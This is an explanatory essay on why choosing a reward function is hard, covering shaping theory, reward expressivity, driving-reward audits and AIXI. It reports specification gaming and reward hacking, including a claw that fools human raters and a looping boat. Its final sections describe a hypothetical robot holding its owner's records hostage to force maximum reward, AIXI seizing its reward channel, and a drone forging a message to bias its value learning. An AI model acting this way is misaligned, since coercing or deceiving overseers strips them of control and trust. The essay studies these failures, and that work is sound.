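# The reward-function selection problem: why grounding rewards in actions and observations does not say what to reward

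## What a reward function is and what its inputs leave open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, chess and video games at superhuman level, to control robots, and to teach large language models mathematics and coding after their initial training on text. In each of these projects, someone had to choose a reward function, the rule that computes the reward from what happened. The system's eventual behaviour depends heavily on this rule.

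Some proposals for building more general AI systems describe what the reward should depend on. It might depend on the system's actions and sensor readings or, as the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed, on measurements in the world such as heart rate, profit and exam results. Such a proposal specifies the inputs that the reward function may use, but not the rule for turning them into a reward. A designer who uses heart rate must still decide whether a higher one is good or bad, and how many exam marks a given change in it is worth. The reward-function selection problem is the problem of choosing one rule among all those that use the permitted inputs.

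### Agents, histories and rewards

*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) summarizes the usual vocabulary. An *agent* makes decisions, and the *world* is everything else. At each step the agent takes an *action* and receives an *observation*, which may be incomplete information about the world. It also receives a reward from a source it does not directly control, and its goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

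Suppose a heater controller has two actions, heat and idle, and its thermometer returns one of two observations, cold or warm. The *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, so "heat, warm, idle, cold" is a history of two steps. A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing its next action given the history, such as "heat if the last reading was cold, otherwise idle". A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same history.

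The *return* is the sum of rewards over time. Designers often give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. If the controller earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. When outcomes depend on chance, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A *value function* is the agent's estimate, learned from experience, of the return that will follow from a situation or plan, whereas the reward function comes from the designer.

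Suppose that heating always produces a warm reading and idling always produces a cold one. Here are three reward functions for the controller, all of which use the latest action and observation and nothing else:

| Latest step | 1 for warmth | 1 for warmth, minus 0.4 for heating | 1 for warmth, minus 1.5 for heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat, warm | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| heat, cold | 0 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
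| idle, warm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| idle, cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy heats at every step under either of the first two functions and never heats under the third. It changes when the penalty for heating exceeds 1, and the designer can't determine what that penalty should be from the list of inputs.

### Counting the options

Choosing what a reward function may depend on leaves open which number it returns. Even in the heater's tiny world, a great many reward functions have the same inputs.

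Two actions and two observations give 4 possible histories of one step and 4 × 4 = 16 of two steps. Suppose the controller runs for two steps and then receives a single reward, 0 or 1, that depends on the complete history. The designer must choose 0 or 1 for each of the 16 histories, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible reward functions. With three steps there are 64 histories and more than 18 quintillion reward functions. If the reward can be any real number, there are infinitely many.

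The count of reward functions overstates the variety of behaviour. A deterministic policy for the two-step controller specifies a first action and a second action for each of the 4 one-step histories, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 such policies, and many reward functions must share an optimal one. For example, the function that always returns 0 and the function that always returns 1 both make all 32 optimal. Even so, a short proof shows that the permitted inputs don't confine the agent to a sensible set of behaviours.

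### Any deterministic policy can be optimal

Let π be any deterministic policy, however strange, and let π(h) be the action it picks after history h. We can define a reward function that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action π(h) after history h, and 0 for any other action. This reward function uses only actions and observations.

The reward at each step is at most 1. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, whatever it observes, so its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest return this rule allows. An agent that departs from π at step t loses γᵗ⁻¹ and cannot make up the loss, because no other step can give more than 1. So π is optimal, and any other optimal policy differs from it only after histories that never occur.

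Let π be the policy that heats on odd-numbered steps and idles on even-numbered ones, regardless of the temperature. This controller is useless, but the construction gives a reward function under which it is optimal. Allowing the reward to be any function of actions and observations therefore does not rule out any deterministic behaviour.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward function in the standard model, where the policy depends on the current state of the world. Given a policy, the reward function subtracts 1 for each action that the policy never takes in the current state. The policy is then optimal even if it chooses at random, and if it is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. The same idea appears in debates about whether rational agents must pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply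 a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts researcher Rohin Shah's argument that a creature that merely twitches on the ground counts as maximising a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

This reward function contains a complete copy of the policy, and no designer would write one like that. But banning such functions would add a requirement beyond the inputs, and the designer would have to say what it is. Requiring simplicity would not be enough, because a rule that gives a reward of 1 for heating on odd steps and idling on even ones is about as simple as a rule can be. The proof also shows only which policy collects the most reward, and an agent may fail to find that policy.

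### What the inputs do exclude

Restricting a reward function to actions and observations still constrains it somewhat, because it must return the same number in two different worlds that produce the same history.

The heater's thermometer may read warm because the room is warm or because somebody has put a lamp next to it. If the history of actions and observations is the same in both cases, no reward function on those inputs can reward the first and not the second. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives another example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function only responds to lies that somebody detects, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one.

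Engineers have run into this limit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot claw to grasp objects. From time to time a person watched two short video clips and picked the one closer to success, and the system inferred a reward function from these choices. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that single viewpoint. The team solved the problem by adding visual depth cues that helped people tell a real grasp from a fake one.

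Better inputs can make a distinction available to the reward function, but the designer still has to use it. Even with a camera that shows depth, the designer could just as easily write a reward for hovering.

### Small changes, large effects

Byrnes also gives the example of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, the same training would produce a player that gets better and better at losing. Byrnes argues that if the first version became superhuman at Reversi, the second would become superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", an entirely different game. Both reward functions take the same input, the result of the game.

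A sign flip is easy to notice, but *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a subtler example from a program for teaching students. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Reaching the goal in the opposite corner gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Entering either of two pits also ends the episode and normally gives a reward of −10. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Students can edit all of these numbers.

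When Jueng raised the pit reward to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. The same happened at +20, but for a different reason, as some arithmetic shows.

The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps. The first seven each carry a penalty of 0.1 and the last gives a reward of 10, for a discounted total of 6.380. The shortest route to a pit takes four steps. If the pit gives a reward of R, the discounted total is 0.857R − 0.285, where 0.857 is 0.95³ (the discount on a reward at the fourth step) and 0.285 is the discounted penalty for the three steps before it. The two totals are equal when R = 7.774, so the optimal destination changes from the goal to the pit when R rises above that value.

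At +5, the pit route is worth about 4.0, and the goal is still worth more under the written reward. The agent failed because the pit is nearer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. At +20, the pit route is worth 16.86, and the agent's behaviour was optimal under the written reward. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as a fault in the reward. One has to compute the optimal policy to tell a badly chosen reward from an agent that hasn't learned well.

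The threshold also depends on numbers that a designer may not think of as part of the objective, such as the discount factor. Without discounting, the goal route is worth 9.3 and the pit route R − 0.3, so the threshold rises to 9.6. With a pit reward of 8, an ideal agent would go to the goal without discounting but into the pit with a discount factor of 0.95.

### Changes that make no difference

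Theorists know a good deal about which changes to a reward function are harmless. The main result concerns shaping, which means adding rewards along the way so that the agent learns faster.

Careless shaping can lead an agent to collect bonuses instead of reaching the goal. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1 for moving from cell A to cell B, because B is closer to the goal, and nothing for moving back. It can shuttle between the two cells forever and collect the bonus on every round trip. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Without discounting (γ = 1), a move from a cell with potential 0 to one with potential 1 earns a bonus of 1 and the move back earns −1,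 so the round trip earns no net bonus.

It works in general because the additions cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first addition contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second, discounted by γ, subtracts it. The same happens at every later step. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. All returns therefore shift by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the whole ranking of policies by return stays the same. Shaping does change the speed of learning. To explain this effect, Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the maximum expected hitting cost, a measure of how hard it is to get from one state to another. Dai found that shaping can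 change this measure by a factor of two at most.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based additions are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that lacked this form.

The choice of reward function still matters. Jueng's grid has 20 cells from which the agent can move (the other five are two walls, two pits and the goal) and four moves from each, so a designer could set 80 separate rewards. A potential function accounts for 20 of those degrees of freedom and the overall scale for one more, which leaves 59. More importantly, shaping starts from a given reward function and produces others that lead to the same behaviour. The +5 pit and the +20 pit lie in different families of such functions, as do the Reversi winner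 and the Reversi loser, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between families.

### Does a suitable reward always exist?

So far the difficulty has been that there are too many reward functions to choose from. Other researchers have studied whether some goals have no reward function that expresses them. They start from Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

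In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered a designer who describes a learning agent's task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent might take. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

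Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, knows only which room it is in, and chooses "on" or "off" for the light in each. Alice wants it to choose "on" in exactly one room and doesn't mind which, so two policies are acceptable. If both are optimal, then "on" and "off" must both be optimal in each room. But then choosing "on" in both rooms is also optimal, which Alice didn't want. The same problem arises when the task is to go all the way round a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise, because whether a move is right depends on which way the agent was already going.

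These cases also arise when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them.

One solution is to let the reward depend on earlier steps. A rule that rewards the robot for choosing the opposite of what it chose in the previous room solves Alice's problem. The other solution is to give the reward several components instead of a single number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that such a reward can pick out every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

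Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories and between lotteries over histories, and they state five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a mixture of A and C is better than the same mixture of B and C.
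- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility function u over histories. One can then define the reward for a new step as how much that step raises u. This always works, but the reward may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward suffices exactly when the fifth condition also holds, and Alice's light-switch task violates that condition.

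Some reasonable goals also violate the classical axioms. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected profit among plans whose expected safety score is at least 0. Plan A has profit 0.5 and safety 0, and plan B has profit 1 and safety −1, so the designer prefers A because B isn't allowed. Plan C has profit 0 and safety 1. A coin flip between A and C has expected profit 0.25 and expected safety 0.5, while a coin flip between B and C has expected profit 0.5 and expected safety 0. Both coin flips are allowed, so the designer now prefers the one with B, which violates the independence axiom. No single reward function can represent such a goal for every choice of plans.

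People's goals may not satisfy the five conditions, but it matters more for the selection problem that these theorems take the designer's preferences as given. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that returns a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists, but its input includes the list of acceptable policies. The construction by Bowling and colleagues requires the designer's preferences over all histories, which then determine the reward function up to a scale factor. (Shaping is no exception, because it changes how unfinished histories compare.) The theorems establish when a suitable reward exists, but identifying it requires somebody to supply a preference ordering, which is at least as hard to write down as the reward.

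### How the choice goes wrong

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

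The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. They used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

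Looping in the lagoon scored more than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. By Jueng's test, then, the boat looped because the written reward was higher for looping, not because it had failed to explore. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward without the potential-based form, which is why the boat could gain reward by looping.

The catalogue by Dharna and colleagues shows that such outcomes are still common. In combat tasks based on StarCraft II, designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so instead of finishing those enemies off, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. In both games, the reward would have looked sensible to anyone who didn't consider that targets reappear or shields regenerate. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would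 have gone in circles on a course with a different layout. A designer therefore has to judge a reward function together with the environment in which the agent will earn it. This remains true with better learning algorithms because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, which a well-chosen reward does not prevent. The agent learns a goal that fits the reward in training but not in new situations. Researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level, and rewarded it for getting the coin. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. During training, a reward for reaching the end would have returned the same numbers as the reward for the coin, so the agent's experience did not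 distinguish the two goals. Preventing the failure required training levels in which the coin was not at the end, rather than a different reward function.

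## Driving rewards: the same measurements, different values

Researchers who train driving agents largely agree on what to measure. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists reward terms for safety, reaching the destination, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Many papers penalize speeding, jerky motion or a high risk of imminent collision. Papers differ much more in the values they assign to each outcome, and under some published values a crash gets a higher reward than staying parked.

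### Nineteen papers and eight checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so Knox and colleagues usually had to write to the papers' authors.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks. Four can show that a reward function is flawed: it includes shaping that may change the best policy, ranks two trips in the opposite order from people, tolerates more risk than people do, or has a loophole that agents learn to exploit. The other four are warning signs. The reward function may leave out an outcome that matters or count one twice, its designers may have tuned it by trial and error, or their paper may describe it incompletely.

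At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, rewarding driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or passing other cars, rather than outcomes. These habits often accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight showed that the best policy stayed the same, as it would have with potential-based shaping.

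### A crash, a parked car and a completed trip

The second check needs two trips whose order nobody disputes. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. Here are four of the nine, without discounting:

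| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 0.00002 for a total wreck | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving (2018) | 100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The 2018 town function rewards the car with its speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, half of a one-kilometre trip takes 30 seconds and adds 18,000 to the total. Hitting another vehicle then subtracts 100, and one second in the opposite lane subtracts another 1,000. The collision penalty cancels about 0.17 seconds of driving at that speed. It would have to exceed 17,000 for a car that stayed parked to have the higher total.

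The highway and intersection functions have the same collision penalty of 10, but they rank the two trips in opposite orders because their other rewards differ in size. On the highway, a fast car earns about 1 point thirty times a second, so it makes up for the penalty in a third of a second. The intersection function gives only 1 point for the whole crossing.

### The crash rate a reward function accepts

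A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

For the intersection function, let p be the probability that a crossing succeeds. The two options are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and a crashed one covers half of that, so the result is one collision every 0.11 km. Any agent that crashes less often than this has a higher expected return for driving than for staying put.

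The accepted distance between collisions also depends on the time limit. The penalty for waiting is 0.01 every fifth of a second, which adds up to 1 over the 20 seconds allowed. The same designers allowed 60 seconds at intersections with obstructed views, where the total would be 3. If a successful crossing takes as long as before, the accepted distance falls to about 0.05 km, which more than doubles the accepted crash rate with no change to the collision penalty.

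The strictest of the nine reward functions, designed for driving through crowds, allows about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most police-reported crashes per kilometre, and multiplied that group's crash rate by 37 to account for illegal drunkenness. The reward function allows 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as this estimate for drunk teenagers.

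The comparison is rough, but the differences between the two sets of figures could hardly explain a factor of 2,000. The human figures average over all kinds of road, whereas one would expect more crashes per kilometre in crowds and at intersections. One of the nine functions was also for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A designer might deliberately keep the collision penalty low, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is too high. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents settled at speeds near zero when the rewards penalized collisions and gave nothing for progress. Knox and colleagues argue that designers can avoid this problem by starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Either way, the final penalty should reflect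 the risk that people would accept on a real road.

### What has changed since

Newer designs avoid some of these faults. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual sum of many terms with one main term, the percentage of the route completed. Minor violations such as speeding multiply this reward by a factor below 1, and a collision ends the run, so the agent earns no further reward.

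They had seen an older reward function teach agents to wait at green lights. It paid cars for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so an agent could collect easy reward by letting the green phase pass. The older function was also sensitive to the training settings. When Jaeger and colleagues raised the number of simulated steps behind each update of the policy from 256 to 1,024, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 with the older reward and rose from 21 to 38 with theirs. (The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for violations.)

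By Knox and colleagues' arithmetic, however, the new reward still ranks a crash above staying parked. Completing the route adds 100 and a collision subtracts only 1, so a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 and a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the subtraction small so that it wouldn't discourage an untrained agent from setting off. Their reward gives the highest return to a perfect drive, and with far more training data their agent hit other vehicles much less often than the older one (0.36 against 2.42 on the benchmark's measure). But the reward's ranking of imperfect drives remains doubtful. Knox and colleagues had already pointed out that rewarding the fraction of a route completed gives the same expected score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although they would much rather use the second.

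*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) ranks a crash below standing still, at least over short stretches. It scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time and replaces the whole score with −5 if the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, so progress earlier in the same stretch can't make up for a crash.

Designers still choose very different values. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle, and a penalty of 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Under these values alone, an agent would score higher by hitting a car than by swerving off the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained two agents with identical networks and different rewards. Both received 2 for reaching the goal, but the penalty for a collision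 was 0.5 for one and 3 for the other. If every trip ended in either the goal or one collision, and nothing else counted, driving would score higher than staying parked once more than 20 percent of trips succeeded for the first agent, and more than 60 percent for the second.

Another approach is to put off choosing a reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) drew most of the penalty weights at random and gave them to the agent as inputs, so that one network learned to drive under many different rewards. This filled the simulator with varied drivers, but anyone who used the network for a real car would still have to choose the weights.

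The exact weights also sometimes seem to matter little. In tests for *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights of a driving planner's reward had only a minor effect on its benchmark score, while removing whole terms lowered the score more. A designer who has found weights that work may be able to change them a fair amount with little effect, but still has to find them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which it considers impractical to apply by hand in a domain this complex.

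### Thirty experts and four numbers

Most designers choose reward values by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and try again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well this method works on a task much simpler than driving.

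The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The 30 participants, most of them graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and only four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus.

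A simple correct answer was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 53 percent of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. When they were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the submissions worked.

Booth and colleagues trace most of these failures to participants judging how good each condition was while paying little attention to how the rewards would add up. Eighty-three percent of participants reasoned this way. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 on most steps, whereas walking to the food risks thirst and repeated rewards of −1 on the way back.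 Another participant warned aloud against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for it.

The second problem was overfitting, which here means tuning a reward to one learning algorithm so that it works poorly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function that each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several functions and made a final choice that worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68 percent), an earlier function clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. With an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's discarded function gave about 28 hunger-free steps per run, compared with 0.2 for the final choice.

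This definition of overfitting is broad, since losing with one algorithm out of three is enough. But a larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

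### Does testing catch bad rewards?

A practitioner could reply that nobody deploys the first reward they write, and that testing and revision catch bad rewards. Some evidence supports this. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they think trial and error is probably the reason. Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem with green lights by watching trained agents.

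The participants in the experiment could also test and revise their reward functions. They tried four on average, and half changed the reward at least once after noticing a mistake. Most still submitted a reward function that failed in the hard layout. The food and water stayed in the same place while each agent trained, so a designer who trained only a few agents might never have seen a hard layout. A driving team has the same difficulty with rare traffic situations.

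The experiment can't show that a company with years of testing would do as badly as people with an hour and a toy problem. But the participants knew exactly how Booth and colleagues would score the result, an advantage that driving teams lack. A team without an agreed measure of good driving has to judge each revision by eye or by a benchmark that someone else designed.

### What fixed the numbers

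Designers did better when they had information about how people weigh outcomes against each other, especially under risk. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests choosing a few outcomes to measure, then adjusting their weights until the reward ranks risky prospects as the designer does.

For example, suppose a completed trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These values rank the three outcomes correctly. But a policy that completes 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. A designer who would rather stay parked than take that risk has to set the reward for a crash below −90.

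In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. They gave 11 practitioners the hunger-and-thirst task, a ranking of 12 sample runs and a series of choices between two reward functions. Without the score, participants picked the function that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent with it. They had the ranking in both cases, so the score mainly saved them from having to add up rewards, a step Booth's participants had neglected.

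Setting the weights from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated moon lander to match an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Some of them saw a score for how well their weights matched those choices. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even those who saw the score revised their weights 44 times on average. The researchers then had a program learn the reward from people's comparisons. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this produced distinct driving styles that matched different preferences.

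A designer can also start with an acceptable crash rate and calculate the collision penalty it requires. Suppose the intersection agent should accept no more than one collision per 2,000 km, roughly the rate Knox and colleagues' comparison implies for drunk teenage drivers. That is about 100,000 successful crossings per crash. Each success is worth 1.8 more than waiting, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

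Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring every outcome in money, because governments have already priced some of the hardest trade-offs. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes it worth $11.60 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death. Other outcomes have no established price. The penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and it isn't clear how to price a passenger's fright when the car brakes late.

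## Reward in the observation stream: AIXI and Dewey's alternative

Teams that train driving agents write a formula for the reward and then struggle to set the numbers in it. Theorists who study general-purpose agents often leave out the formula and treat the reward as an outside input that is part of what the agent observes. Their standard model is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

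*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from two older theories. Sequential decision theory identifies the best actions for an agent that knows how probable each outcome is. Solomonoff induction provides the probabilities when they are unknown, by giving more weight to simpler explanations of the data. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly, but theorists use it to work out what an extremely capable learner would do.

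### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. It assumes that the world is some computer program that turns actions into percepts, without knowing which program. At step k it finds the policy with the highest value of

Σ 2⁻ᴸ × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

and takes the action that this policy recommends. The sum runs over every program that would have produced all the percepts so far, given AIXI's past actions. L is the length of the program in bits, so each additional bit halves the program's weight. The r's are the rewards that the program would produce from the present step k to the final step m if AIXI followed the policy. As Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI has to average over programs because it doesn't know the true one.

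Suppose one step remains and only two programs still fit the history. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter has four times the weight, or 0.8 of the total against 0.2. Pulling a lever would give a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one. Waiting would give 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. The weighted average reward is 0.8 for pulling and 0.6 for waiting, so AIXI pulls the lever.

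The formula doesn't explain why pulling the lever should earn 1. Whoever controls the reward channel decides that, and could reward AIXI for losing at chess as easily as for winning. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI starts out uncertain about both the environment and the reward function, and considers simpler ones more probable. AIXI tries to discover the reward function, but the designer still has to choose it.

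AIXI's optimality doesn't help in choosing a reward function. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI achieves the highest possible score. A high score shows that an agent is good at obtaining reward, whether or not the rewarded tasks are worth doing.

### Dewey's objection and his replacement

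*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that reinforcement learning in the real world produces agents whose goal is reward itself, which doesn't match human goals. The formula above shows why, since it contains the rewards r but no term for the goal they stand for. Designers may try to reward only useful work, but if AIXI learns of an easier route to the same rewards, the formula ranks that route higher.

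Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a hypothetical household robot that gets its reward from a remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends an encrypted signal. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum.

The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar, earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI as unable to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually seizes its reward. But the argument is about an ideal planner. A less capable agent may never discover this easier route to reward, just as Jueng's grid agent never learned what the goal was worth.

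Dewey's replacement, the *value learner*, has no special reward input. It has a set of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to a complete history, and it is unsure which one is right. For each available action it calculates

Σ P(h) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

and it takes the action with the highest total. The outer sum covers every history h that could follow, weighted by its probability P(h) given the action and the past. The inner sum covers every candidate U, weighted by its probability given the evidence in that history. AIXI is the special case with a single candidate, the sum of the rewards in the history.

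### What the candidates and their weights decide

Seizing a reward channel no longer automatically raises the agent's total, because a candidate utility function need not depend on that channel. But the designer now has to supply the candidate functions and the rule for weighing them, which Dewey's abstract calls "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the utility function.

*Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose it has two candidate utility functions, each with a probability of 0.5. The first gives 1 for a delivery to the home, the second gives 2 for a delivery to the workplace, and both give 0 for any other outcome. Without further evidence, flying to the home has an expected utility of 0.5 and flying to the workplace has 1. If the drone can first ask the customer and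 get a truthful answer, its expected utility rises to 1.5, because it earns 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it asks before delivering.

Suppose the designer's rule treats any text message that reads "work" as proof of the second candidate, whoever sent it. The drone can then send the message itself, fly to the workplace and expect 2, which is more than it expects from asking. Under a rule that ignores the drone's own messages, the forged message leaves the weights unchanged and the trip is worth only 1.

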